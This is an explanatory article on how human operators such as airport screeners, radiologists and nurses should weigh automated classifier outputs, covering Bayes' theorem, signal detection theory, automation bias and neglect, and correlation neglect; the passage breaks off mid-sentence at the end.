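# How human operators update their beliefs on automated classifications

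## What a classifier's output tells an operator

An automated classifier is a machine or program that sorts cases into categories, such as bags with and without explosives, or mammograms with and without cancer. In many workplaces, a person called the operator receives the classifier's output and decides what to do about the case. Probability theory sets a standard for how much that output should change what the operator believes, and psychologists have compared people's judgements with this standard since the 1960s.

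### Three operators at work

A screener at an airport checkpoint looks at an X-ray image of each cabin bag and, at many airports, has 15 seconds to pass it or send it for a search. An explosives detection system analyses the same image and draws a frame around any area that might contain explosive material. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz et al., 2025) reports that current machines flag 75–90% of explosives and 6–20% of bags without any, and that newer machines based on computed tomography could soon bring false alarms below 5%. Real threats are extremely rare, so airports raise the rate at which screeners see threats to about 2–4% by projecting stored pictures of weapons and bombs into the scans of real bags and by running covert tests.

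In breast screening, the output is often a score. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women. For half of them, a program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and flagged roughly the top 1%. Radiologists could see the score while reading the images. They were told to recall flagged women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false positive, but they recalled only 38.9% of them.

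Bedside monitors give nurses in an emergency department crude, frequent outputs. They sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate or oxygen level leaves a set range, and also when a sensor comes loose. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) counted 396,011 alarms over two months in three Swedish emergency departments, about one every 30 seconds at the two busier hospitals. About 85% were technical alarms, such as those for a loose sensor. The researchers could not establish how many of the others were false, but one nurse they interviewed mentioned the story of the boy who cried wolf.

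The form of the output matters too. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) compares three forms: a binary alarm, which is either on or off; a likelihood alarm, which grades its warnings by how likely a threat is; and an automated decision. The worked example below uses the binary alarm because it is the easiest to reason about.

### Error rates and predictive values

The base rate is the share of all cases that have the condition the classifier is meant to detect. The hit rate is how often the classifier gives an alarm when the condition is present, and the false-alarm rate is how often it gives one when the condition is absent. Medical writers call the hit rate "sensitivity" and one minus the false-alarm rate "specificity".

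An engineer measures the hit and false-alarm rates by feeding the machine cases whose true state is known. The operator sees the output without knowing the true state, and so needs the predictive value, which is the probability that a given output is right. Cazares (2015), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, describes this as a gap between the developer's view and the operator's view, and uses it to explain complaints that systems which did well in testing disappoint in the field. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, assume that operators can estimate predictive values reasonably well from experience, but not the underlying hit and false-alarm rates.

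It is easy to confuse a false-alarm rate with a predictive value. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review of research in intensive care, cites estimates that 72–99% of monitor alarms are non-actionable or clinically irrelevant. This is a share of alarms, so it bears on the predictive value. A false-alarm rate that high would mean that monitors sound for most stable patients. The figure also depends on what counts as the condition. An alarm for a dip in oxygen that lasts a few seconds is correct if the condition is low oxygen, but false if the condition is a patient who needs the nurse to act.

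### The baggage example in counts

Suppose that 2% of bags hold a banned item, and that the classifier has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is slightly better than most machines now at checkpoints. Out of 10,000 bags, 200 hold a banned item and 9,800 do not, and the classifier labels them as follows.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned item | 180 | 20 | 200 |
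| No banned item | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

A screener who sees an alarm is looking at one of 670 bags, of which 180 hold a banned item, so the probability that the bag holds one is 180/670, or about 27%. A screener who sees no alarm is looking at one of 9,330 bags, of which 20 hold a banned item, so the probability is about 0.2%.

Nearly three in four alarms are false, even though the classifier errs on only about 5% of bags. Clean bags outnumber the others by 49 to 1, so the 5% of clean bags that set off an alarm outnumber the 90% of other bags that do. Overall accuracy is a poor guide in such conditions, because this classifier is right on 94.9% of bags, while one that never gave an alarm would be right on 98%.

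Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) pointed out that even very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds can produce mostly false alarms, because dangerous conditions are usually so rare. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* describes how police in Cardiff had this problem in 2017, when they ran facial-recognition software on camera footage from around the city during the Champions League final.

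### Bayes' theorem in odds form

The counts are an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence. The theorem is simplest in terms of odds. If a condition has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 2% corresponds to odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The theorem then reads:

odds after the output = odds before the output × likelihood ratio

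The likelihood ratio is the probability of the output when the condition is present divided by its probability when the condition is absent. For an alarm, this is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.90/0.05 = 18. For silence, it is the miss rate divided by the rate of correct silence, here 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. The odds after an alarm are therefore 18 to 49, a probability of 18/67, or about 27%. After silence, they are about 0.105 to 49, a probability of about 0.2%.

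The odds form keeps apart two things that a predictive value runs together. The likelihood ratio belongs to the classifier, and the prior odds belong to the place where it is at work. Move the same machine to a checkpoint where one bag in 1,000 holds a banned item, and an alarm means a probability of 1.8%. Where one bag in ten does, it means 67%. (This takes for granted that the hit and false-alarm rates survive the move, which they may not if the bags are of a different sort.)

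Laboratory studies can overstate the predictive value of an alarm in practice, because experimenters often raise the base rate to get enough trials. In the experiment by Huegli and colleagues, 12% of the images contained a bomb, and 48 of the machine's 80 alarms were correct, a predictive value of 60%. At a base rate of 2%, the same machine would have a predictive value of about 18%.

A positive result can be strong evidence even when its predictive value is low. The textbook chapter *Bayesian Inference and Human Inference* (2016) gives the example of a blood test with a hit rate of 99.5% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, for a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 199 and raises the probability of disease 166-fold, from 0.1% to about 17%, but only about one positive result in six is correct.

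Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, found that slightly under 90% of Norwegian mammograms in the top 5% of risk scores were not cases of cancer. Cancer was present in six or seven examinations per 1,000, so a score in that range has a likelihood ratio between 15 and 20. A high score on a mammogram is about as strong evidence as the alarm in the baggage example, but its predictive value is lower because cancer is rarer in a screening population than banned items are in that example. Hernström and colleagues explain that they showed radiologists the scores in the Swedish trial partly so that the radiologists would know how common cancer was among examinations like the one they were reading.

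Many studies take the logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds. This turns multiplication into addition, so each piece of evidence adds or subtracts a fixed amount whatever the starting point. In natural logarithms, the screener starts at −3.89. An alarm adds 2.89, bringing the log-odds to −1.00, while silence subtracts 2.25, bringing them to −6.14. These two changes are similar in size, although the alarm seems to matter far more in percentages, where it produces a rise of 25 points and silence a fall of less than 2.

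Operators can also combine evidence from more than one classifier. Cazares imagines a cargo scanner with the same error rates as the baggage classifier. Slightly under 1% of the items it scans are dangerous, so 15% of its alarms are true. Every item that sets it off goes to a second machine, which flags 88 of the 90 dangerous items and 25 of the 500 harmless ones. Of the items that set off both machines, 78% are dangerous. The probability after the first alarm is the base rate for the second machine. If the second machine had repeated the first one's mistakes, its alarms would have added no information.

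The Bayesian benchmark is the belief an operator would reach by using all the available evidence correctly. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), a rational operator who knows the classifier's error rates starts from the base rate and updates on both the classifier's output and their own observations. The 27% is the benchmark for a screener who has not yet looked at the image.

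### Belief, decision and trust

The screener believes there is a 27% chance that this bag contains a bomb. What to do also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. A 27% chance of a bomb is ample reason to open a bag. The same chance of a tumour would justify another scan, but hardly an operation.

A person can doubt an alarm and still be right to act on it. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) gives the example of a control room where an alert signals that a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. Given the alert's high predictive value and the costs involved, the operator's best policy is to start the cleaning at every alert, even when they think there is still milk inside. Someone who saw only the operator's actions could not tell that they doubted the alert.

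Trust is an attitude towards the system as a whole, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Compliance and reliance are what people do with the system's outputs. Compliance means acting on an alarm as if it were true, and reliance means not acting as long as there is no alarm. Trust and compliance do not always move together. Huegli and colleagues divided professional screeners into three groups whose machine made different kinds of false alarm. Average trust was close to 3 on a seven-point scale in all three groups, but compliance with false alarms differed. It was lowest in the group where every false alarm fell on an image with a gun or knife elsewhere in the bag, perhaps because those screeners had learned to search the rest of the image.

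### Too little use and too much

Operators can depart from the benchmark by giving the classifier's evidence too little weight relative to their own, which is called automation neglect, or too much, which is called automation bias. For example, a screener who passed every bag that raised no alarm without looking at it would also miss the 20 banned items that the classifier missed, including any that were easy to see.

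When false alarms are common, the usual worry is that operators will use the classifier too little. In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020), screeners working with a machine that had a false-alarm rate of 20% and a predictive value of 0.3 ignored about half of its true alarms on difficult targets. In *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units*, a survey in São Paulo, 28 of 33 nurses and 41 of 59 nursing technicians agreed that frequent false alarms reduce attention or response.

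It is hard to establish whether such behaviour amounts to neglect, and how well a study can do so depends largely on what it measures. Some experiments ask people for a probability, which researchers can compare directly with a figure like 27%. Psychologists used such experiments to report base-rate neglect, the tendency to give the prior probability too little weight. Other studies record choices. A screener who passes a bag despite an alarm may have underrated the alarm, or may have weighed it properly and then found nothing suspicious in the image.

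A third group of studies measures accuracy over many cases, which is what patients and passengers care about most. In the Swedish trial, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) reports that, in the final results, 12% fewer cancers surfaced between screenings with AI support. The gain comes from the whole procedure, so it does not show how much weight any radiologist gave to a score. Accuracy can also suffer when nobody has misjudged a probability. In the experiment by Huegli and colleagues, screeners missed more knives when the machine framed a harmless part of the same bag, possibly because the frame drew their eyes away or led them to stop searching early.

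## Theory: how an ideal operator would combine the evidence

The 27% benchmark in the baggage example leaves out the image, which is also evidence, though rarely clear-cut. Signal detection theory describes such evidence in numbers, so it can be used to calculate how an ideal operator would use the image and the alarm together.

### Signal detection theory

The idea behind the theory goes back to Gustav Fechner, a nineteenth-century founder of experimental psychology. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) illustrates it with a person who holds a weight of 20 grams in one hand and 18 grams in the other. The heavier weight usually feels heavier, but sometimes the lighter one does. Fechner attributed this to random noise in the nervous system. On this view, a person who picks the wrong weight does so because it felt heavier on that occasion, not because they were guessing.

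X-ray images can mislead a screener in a similar way. Suppose a single number represents how suspicious each image looks to the screener. Bags with a banned item look more suspicious on average, but a hairdryer can look like a pistol, and a knife seen edge-on can look harmless. The numbers for bags with and without a banned item therefore form two overlapping distributions. In the simplest version of the theory, both are normal with the same standard deviation.

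Discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0, the curves coincide and the screener cannot tell the bags apart. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) describes a d′ of 5 as near-perfect performance.

The screener still has to decide how much suspicion is enough for a search. This level is the cutoff, c, which researchers usually measure from the midpoint between the two peaks. If d′ is 1.5, the peaks lie at −0.75 and +0.75. A screener with a cutoff of 0 then searches 77% of the bags that hold a banned item and 23% of those that do not. With a cutoff of +1, the same screener searches 40% and 4%. The screener reads images equally well in both cases but is less willing to call for a search at the higher cutoff.

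Researchers can recover both quantities from a hit rate H and a false-alarm rate F. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A negative c means a bias towards "present", and a positive c means a bias towards "absent".

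The distinction matters because the share of correct answers depends on both. Wixted imagines two people who take a memory test in which half the faces are old and half are new. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly calls 16% of the new ones old. For the other, the rates are 98% and 50%. The first person gets 84% of the answers right and the second only 74%, yet both have a d′ of about 2. The second is more willing to call a face old. Stanislaw and Todorov give an example from medicine. In 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America pointed out that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. This seemed mysterious until it turned out to be partly because they used different cutoffs.

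The formulas also apply to machines. The baggage classifier has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, which give it a d′ of 2.93 and a cutoff of +0.18. It is therefore much better at telling the bags apart than the screener with a d′ of 1.5. From here on, that screener is the operator.

### One cutoff after an alarm, another after silence

In 1985 Robinson and Sorkin proposed the contingent criterion model ("criterion" is another word for cutoff). It applies to an operator who watches over a process with the support of an automated subsystem that also watches it. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) calls this operator an alerted monitor. The classifier gives its output first. The operator then examines the case and compares their own evidence with a cutoff, which is low if the classifier raised an alarm and high if it did not.

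The best position for each cutoff follows from Bayes' theorem in a few steps. Let p be the probability that the condition is present given the output, which is 27% after an alarm and 0.2% after silence. Let x be the strength of the operator's own evidence. With two normal curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio of x is e raised to the power d′x, so the operator's log-odds change by exactly d′x. If the operator's evidence is independent of the classifier's, the odds after both are:

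p/(1 − p) × e^(d′x)

The operator should say "present" when these odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. (Each cost is the amount by which the wrong decision is worse than the right one.) Rearranged, the likelihood ratio of the operator's own evidence has to exceed a threshold, which the literature calls β:

β = (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (1 − p)/p

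Since the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is d′x, the cutoff itself is:

c* = ln β / d′

In the baggage example, (1 − p)/p is 490/180, or 2.72, after an alarm and 9,310/20, or 465.5, when there is no alarm. The table gives the resulting cutoffs and those for a screener who has no classifier and knows only that 2% of bags hold a banned item.

| | No classifier | After an alarm | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
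| Equal costs | +2.59 | +0.67 | +4.10 |
| A miss costs 50 times as much | −0.01 | −1.94 | +1.49 |

If missing a banned item and searching a clean bag are equally bad, the screener should search only the bags that are more likely than not to hold a banned item. An alarm alone does not make a banned item that likely, so the image must also look somewhat suspicious. The ideal screener finds about 96 of the 180 banned items that set off the alarm, but also searches 38 of the 490 clean bags that set it off. When there is no alarm, the screener searches almost no bags. Only about one banned item in 2,400 looks suspicious enough to pass the cutoff of 4.10, so the 20 items that the classifier missed get through.

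This makes little sense at a checkpoint, because a needless search takes a few minutes and a missed weapon may kill people. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless search, the screener should search whenever the probability of a banned item exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. After an alarm, the screener now searches unless the image looks very innocent. This clears 57 of the 490 clean bags and lets through fewer than one of the 180 banned items. When there is no alarm, the screener searches 122 of the 9,330 bags and finds four or five of the 20 items that the classifier missed.

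So a screener who never searches a bag that raised no alarm may be behaving ideally or may be searching too few bags, depending on how much worse a missed threat is than a needless search. To call this behaviour automation bias, one must first establish that ratio, or at least what the operator understood it to be. A ratio of 50 to 1 is not especially high. At 10,000 to 1, the cutoff after silence falls to about −2.0, and the ideal screener searches some 90% of the clean bags that raised no alarm. Airports could not operate like that, but the model accounts for queues only to the extent that they make a needless search worse.

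Meyer and Kuchar (2020) point out in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* that the ideal shift in ln β between alarm and silence depends only on the classifier's error rates. In the baggage example, this shift is 5.14. The base rate and the ratio of costs affect the positions of the two cutoffs but not the distance between them, which is the shift in ln β divided by the operator's d′. The cutoffs are 3.4 apart for the screener with a d′ of 1.5, but would be only 1.7 apart for a screener with a d′ of 3, because that screener's own evidence is better.

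An alarm and the absence of one need not shift the operator's best cutoff by the same amount. A classifier with a low cutoff gives alarms freely, so the absence of an alarm is more informative than an alarm. In Meyer and Kuchar's worked example of such a classifier, the operator and the classifier both have a d′ of 1, and a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. The operator's best cutoff without any aid is −0.69. An alarm lowers it to −1.32, while the absence of an alarm raises it by more, to +0.31.

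### How much the combination can gain

The model also predicts how well the operator and the classifier do together. *Calculating Optimal d′ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement to *Leaving money on the table* (2025), gives the calculation. The joint hit rate is the operator's hit rate after an alarm times the classifier's hit rate, plus the operator's hit rate after silence times the classifier's miss rate. For the screener who treats a miss as 50 times as costly, this is 0.90 × 0.996 + 0.10 × 0.230, or 92%. The joint false-alarm rate is calculated the same way, using the operator's false-alarm rates and the classifier's false-alarm and correct-rejection rates, and is 0.05 × 0.883 + 0.95 × 0.013, or 5.6%. These rates give a d′ of 2.99, barely above the classifier's own 2.93.

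Part of the reason is that a binary alarm throws information away. The classifier may have found one bag faintly suspicious and another extremely so, but the screener sees the same frame on both. If the classifier passed on its graded evidence and the screener used it perfectly, the joint discriminability would be:

d′ joint = √(d′operator² + d′classifier²)

The formula follows from adding log-odds. The operator's evidence contributes d′operator times its strength, and the classifier's contributes d′classifier times its strength, so an ideal operator weights each source in proportion to its d′. The peaks of this weighted sum lie d′operator² + d′classifier² apart, and its standard deviation is the square root of the same quantity. Dividing the distance between the peaks by the standard deviation gives the formula. Bartlett and McCarley call this strategy optimal weighting, and no way of combining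 two independent sources does better. For the screener and the baggage classifier, the joint d′ would be √(1.5² + 2.93²), or 3.29.

For binary alarms, Meyer and Kuchar searched numerically for the best results and fitted an approximation to them:

d′ joint ≈ √(d′operator² + d′classifier² − 0.3 × d′operator × d′classifier)

This comes to 3.08 in the baggage example. The screener reaches only 2.99 because the approximation assumes that the classifier's cutoff is the one that gives the best joint result.

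Differences in d′ are hard to picture, so the next table converts them into mistakes per 10,000 bags, assuming a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless search. The last column gives the total harm as an equivalent number of needless searches.

| | Banned items missed | Clean bags searched | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screener alone | 44.5 | 2,261 | 4,490 |
| Search after every alarm and never otherwise | 20 | 490 | 1,490 |
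| Screener with two ideal cutoffs | 16.0 | 550 | 1,350 |
| Ideal weighting of graded evidence | 9.9 | 497 | 990 |

Most of the improvement comes from having the classifier. A screener who always followed it would cut the cost by two thirds, and also making perfect use of what they saw themselves would cut only about another 9%. Showing the screener graded evidence could bring a further reduction more than twice as large as that 9%, if they knew how to weigh it.

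The classifier's cutoff can matter more than the operator's skill. When misses and needless searches again count as equally bad, the ideal screener makes about 142 mistakes per 10,000 bags (104 misses and 38 needless searches). If an engineer raised the classifier's cutoff to suit that weighting, the classifier would make about 115 mistakes without a screener. An ideal operator with a badly set alarm therefore does worse than a well-set alarm alone, because the binary output leaves out information that the operator cannot recover.

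### When to follow the classifier and when to ignore it

An ideal operator never ignores informative evidence, but the gain from using it can be tiny. Combining an operator's judgment with a classifier's helps most when neither is much better than the other. By Meyer and Kuchar's calculations, an operator with a d′ of 1 can reach about 1.3 with an equally good binary classifier. With a classifier whose d′ is 0.5, the same operator reaches only 1.08 and might as well work alone. With one whose d′ is 2, the pair reach 2.06, and the operator might as well follow the classifier.

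The relative harm of a miss and a needless search can also make the classifier's output irrelevant to the decision. An operator who has no image to look at and must decide on the alarm alone should follow the classifier only if a miss is between 2.7 and 466 times as bad as a needless search. Below 2.7 the operator should pass every bag, and above 466 search every bag, whatever the output. The classifier is equally accurate in all three cases, but outside that range the change in the operator's belief is not enough to change the action.

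*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013) gives a different argument for all-or-nothing use. In its example, an aid is right 70% of the time and a user working alone is right 60% of the time. The user considers each piece of advice and accepts half of it. Considering advice takes time, so when the user rejects it and works out their own answer, they are right only 40% of the time. Overall, the user is right 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55% of the time, which is worse than either the aid or the user alone.

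The example depends on the user being no more likely to accept good advice than bad. Lehner and colleagues defend this as the natural starting assumption, since otherwise the less accurate problem-solver would be spotting the more accurate one's mistakes before working on the problem. They then relax the assumption. A user who accepts 70% of the correct advice and 30% of the incorrect advice is right 66% of the time, which is an improvement but still less than the 70% achieved by accepting all the advice. If the aid is right only 55% of the time but the user accepts 90% of its correct advice and 10% of its incorrect advice, the pair are right 68% of the time, more often than either would be alone. Users can also gain by predicting their own errors. If they can tell in advance, with 70% reliability, whether they would get a problem right, and use the 70% accurate aid only when they expect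 to fail, they are right 74% of the time.

This is consistent with the contingent criterion model, in which considering the classifier's output never hurts an ideal operator. Robinson and Sorkin's operator has independent evidence about each case and overrides the classifier only when that evidence is strong enough, whereas Lehner and colleagues' first user overrides it at random and does worse as a result. A screener who glances at a flagged bag and clears it on a hunch is closer to Lehner and colleagues' user, and would do better to search every flagged bag.

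### How far the output determines the action

If the ideal operator mostly does what the classifier indicates, one may wonder how much the operator is really deciding. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of this. They were concerned above all with autonomous weapons, where governments have promised to keep a human involved in any decision to fire. For an operator who receives a binary output and has the final word, their measure is:

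responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X)

X is the operator's action and Y is the classifier's output. H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. H(X) is zero if the operator always takes the same action, and one bit if they take each of two actions half the time. H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once you know the output. The ratio is 0 if the output determines the action, and 1 if the two are unrelated.

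For an ideal screener who treats a miss as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the uncertainty about whether a given bag will be searched is 0.38 bits before the system's output is known and 0.12 bits after. The screener's responsibility is the share that remains, 0.32. When the two errors are equally bad, responsibility is higher, at 0.47, even though that screener never searches the 93% of bags that trigger no alarm. Responsibility is an average over all bags, and for the 7% that do trigger an alarm, the decision depends heavily on the image.

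Douer and Meyer explain such differences with their finding that an operator relies less on a classifier whose cutoff reflects priorities other than their own. The baggage classifier's cutoff corresponds to a β of 1.7. Without a classifier, the screener would use a β of 0.98 if a miss were 50 times as bad as a false alarm, which is close to the classifier's, and a β of 49 if the two were equally bad, which is far from it. In one of their calculations, the classifier's d′ is three times the operator's. The operator's responsibility is then below 10% when the two share priorities, and 40–50% when their values of β differ more than tenfold.

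With shared priorities, the operator's responsibility depends most on the ratio of the two d′ values. It drops below 20% once the classifier's d′ is more than double the operator's. When the two values are equal, responsibility is 40–60% if both are good and 60–80% if both are poor, because a poor classifier gives the operator little reason to depart from their own view. Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human in the loop does not ensure that the human has much influence, even if the human is perfectly rational and has full authority to overrule the machine.

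The calculation supports that conclusion, but the term "responsibility" overstates what it measures. The score reflects how much an operator's actions vary independently of the classifier's output over many cases, whether or not that variation improves the decisions. An operator who decided by tossing a coin would therefore score 1, the maximum, while one who examined every case carefully and always agreed with the classifier would score 0.

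It also cannot apply to a single event, such as one missed bomb. For such cases, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* compares three sets of probabilities that a rational operator would assign, using all the evidence, only the classifier's information, and only their own observations. The closer the first set is to the second, the less the operator contributed to the belief. A separate score measures how reasonable the chosen action was, given what the operator could have known at the time.

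### What the theory assumes

All these results assume that the operator knows the classifier's hit and false-alarm rates. Small errors in the estimated rates have a limited effect. A screener who believed that the false-alarm rate was 10% instead of 5% would set the cutoff after an alarm 0.46 too high, and the cutoff after silence almost exactly right. Real operators may make much larger errors, since they often have to learn the rates from experience. The operator must also know their own d′, which affects both cutoffs and which few people have ever measured.

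The second large assumption is that the screener's and the classifier's errors are independent. Among bags that hold a banned item, the ones the classifier misses must be no harder for the screener than the rest, and among clean bags, the ones that set off false alarms must look no more suspicious to the screener. Douer and Meyer suggest that this may hold when the two use different properties of the object, such as its optical and its electromagnetic signature. It seems less likely to hold when both use the same X-ray image. Meyer and Kuchar accept that operators and aids will often have correlated information, and that their estimates of the benefit are therefore probably too high.

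Independence also requires that the output leave the operator's own evidence unchanged. Meyer and Kuchar assume that an alert does not alter the two bell curves, but they also cite an experiment whose data suggested that people's discriminability may differ when an alert is present. Perhaps they look more carefully. The knives that screeners missed when a frame drew attention to another part of the bag would be an example of the opposite effect. An aid may also save effort without improving accuracy, and Meyer and Kuchar note that this can be reason enough to install it.

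The assumption that the curves are normal and equally wide is mostly a convenience. Without it, the likelihood-ratio rule still holds, but a single cutoff on the scale of suspicion may no longer express it. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the assumption of equal widths is particularly doubtful, and that researchers cannot check it with a plain yes-or-no task. They can check it if they also ask people to rate their confidence.

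Finally, the base rate must stay constant, or the operator must notice when it changes. If the share of bags with a banned item fell from 2% to 0.1%, every cutoff in the example should rise by 2.0, slightly more than an alarm lowers it. An alarm would then justify about as much suspicion as having no information did before the fall. The entropy measure also requires stability, because it averages over many cases, and an operator who is learning or getting tired behaves differently from one case to the next.

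## Theory: overlapping evidence and biased weights

The formulas for combining an operator's evidence with a classifier's assume that the two make independent errors. At the opposite extreme, a classifier that repeated the operator's reasoning would add no information.

### Counting shared evidence twice

Most operators and classifiers fall between these extremes. A radiologist and a program that read the same chest X-ray respond to many of the same shadows, although the radiologist may also know the patient has a cough. A doctor may form a view from a blood test and then consult a program that used the same result. Log-odds from separate pieces of evidence can be added, but an operator who adds two totals based partly on the same evidence counts the shared part twice.

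Suppose a condition is as likely as not, so the prior log-odds are 0. The operator's evidence and the classifier's each give log-odds of 2, a probability of 88%. The two are equally capable and have half their evidence in common. An operator who assumes independence adds the figures and gets 4, or 98.2%. The correct total is 4/(1 + λ), where λ is the overlap, the share of the classifier's evidence that the operator already has. Here λ is 0.5, so the total is 2.67, or 93.5%.

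The ideal operator subtracts 1.33 for the shared evidence, because they see only the two totals and not what the shared evidence contributed. When both totals are high, a likely reason is that the shared evidence was unusually favourable, since it raises both. If the operator could see that the shared evidence contributed exactly 1, they should subtract 1 and arrive at 3.

Whether the mistake matters depends on the probability above which the operator should act. If that threshold is 50%, they will act at both 93.5% and 98.2%. With equal capability and even prior odds, dividing by 1 + λ never changes the sign of the total, so at this threshold an operator who assumes independence is overconfident but makes the same choices. If the threshold is 95%, they will act here when they should not, because they estimate 98.2% when the correct probability is 93.5%.

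### Weights on the classifier's evidence and one's own

Operators may also give the classifier's evidence the wrong weight for reasons that have nothing to do with overlap. In 1980 the economist David Grether described departures from Bayes' theorem by attaching one weight to the prior log-odds and another to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, adapt his equation to an operator with a classifier. The operator's own assessment, which already includes the base rate, takes the place of the prior:

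log-odds after the output = b × update from the classifier + d × operator's own log-odds

(The weight d is unrelated to the discriminability d′.) The update is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. The correct ratio is how many times more probable the classifier's output is when the condition is present than when it is absent, given everything the operator has already seen. An operator who treats the two sources as independent ignores what they have already seen and calculates the ratio from the classifier's general behavior alone.

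A Bayesian uses the correct update and sets both weights to 1. Automation neglect means b < d, and automation bias means b > d. Signal dependence neglect means using the update that ignores the operator's own evidence, whatever the weights. Correlation neglect is the special case of signal dependence neglect in which the evidence follows normal distributions, as in the example above.

These definitions depend on how b compares with d, not with 1. An operator who sets both to 0.5 therefore shows neither neglect nor bias. Their beliefs stay too close to even odds, but they weight the two sources correctly relative to each other. An operator can also underweight the classifier and ignore the overlap. Agarwal and colleagues estimated a b of 0.26 and a d of 0.88 for radiologists who did both.

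### Which errors can do harm

Some of these errors only waste the classifier's evidence, while others can leave the operator worse off than with no classifier. Agarwal and colleagues prove that automation neglect alone does not leave the operator worse off if d is 1. Suppose an operator's own log-odds are −1, the classifier's output is worth +3, and the operator should act if the total exceeds 0. The ideal operator moves to +2 and acts. An operator with a b of 0.5 moves to +0.5 and also acts. One with a b of 0.2 moves only to −0.4 and does not act, which is the same decision they would have made alone.

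Neglect shortens the move without changing its direction. Whenever a neglectful operator crosses the cutoff, the ideal operator would have crossed it too, so every decision that the classifier changes is a change for the better on the evidence available. (Some of these changes will still turn out badly by chance.)

Overweighting removes this guarantee. Suppose the output is worth only +0.7. The ideal operator moves from −1 to −0.3 and still does not act, but an operator with a b of 2 moves to +0.4 and does. At that weight, outputs worth between 0.5 and 1 are harmful. Weaker outputs leave the operator below the cutoff, and stronger ones would justify acting. The proof shows only that such cases exist. An operator with a mild automation bias may still gain more from strong outputs than they lose on moderate ones.

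A d other than 1 can also do harm if misses and false alarms are not equally bad. When a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless search, a screener should search any bag whose log-odds exceed −3.9. A screener whose own log-odds are −4.2 would pass the bag. But if consulting the classifier led them to multiply their own log-odds by 0.88, they would get −3.7 and search it, even if the classifier's output carried no information.

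Signal dependence neglect can do harm whatever the values of b and d, because it can move the operator in the wrong direction. In the example where the two sources share half their evidence, suppose the operator's log-odds are again 2 but the classifier's are only 0.5. An operator who assumes independence moves up to 2.5, or 92%. The correct total is 2.5/1.5 = 1.67, or 84%, which is lower than the 88% the operator started with. A classifier with half of the operator's favourable evidence would normally have given a higher figure, so the rest of its evidence probably pointed the other way. In this example, any log-odds below 1 from the classifier should make the operator less confident.

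If operators update in the right direction but too little, the classifier still helps them, as it does under automation neglect. If they update too much, whether it helps depends on how close their initial belief was to the cutoff.

### Overlap, awareness and trust

These propositions show that harm is possible but not when to expect it. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) work out when to expect it in a simple case, where the prior odds are even, both kinds of error are equally bad, and the classifier reports its full log-odds rather than a binary alarm. They model the evidence as a pool of equally informative cues, some available only to the operator, some only to the classifier, and some to both. The operator and the classifier each have a capability, τ, that is proportional to the number of cues they have and equals half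 the square of their d′.

Two numbers describe the operator. Awareness, a, runs from 0 to 1, and the operator behaves as if the overlap were a × λ. Trust, t, multiplies the weight on the classifier's evidence. The operator adds up the two log-odds with these weights:

weight on own evidence = (τ_operator − aλ × τ_classifier) / (τ_operator − a²λ² × τ_classifier)

weight on classifier's evidence = t × τ_operator × (1 − aλ) / (τ_operator − a²λ² × τ_classifier)

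With full awareness, a trust of 1 and equal capability, both weights equal 1/(1 + λ), as in the opening example. With no awareness, the weights are 1 and t regardless of the overlap. This is the Grether-type rule with d = 1, b = t and signal dependence neglect.

A trust below 1 means that the operator treats the classifier's outputs as more extreme than the evidence warrants. Trust does not measure how good the operator thinks the classifier is. A weak classifier with well-calibrated outputs already gives modest log-odds, so an operator who knows that it is weak has no reason to discount them further.

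An operator with full awareness and a trust of 1 is always at least as accurate with the classifier as either would be alone. For an operator with no awareness, Kong and colleagues find three regions. In the impairment region the operator is most accurate alone, in the automation region the classifier is most accurate alone, and in the complementarity region between them the operator with the classifier beats both. The boundaries are:

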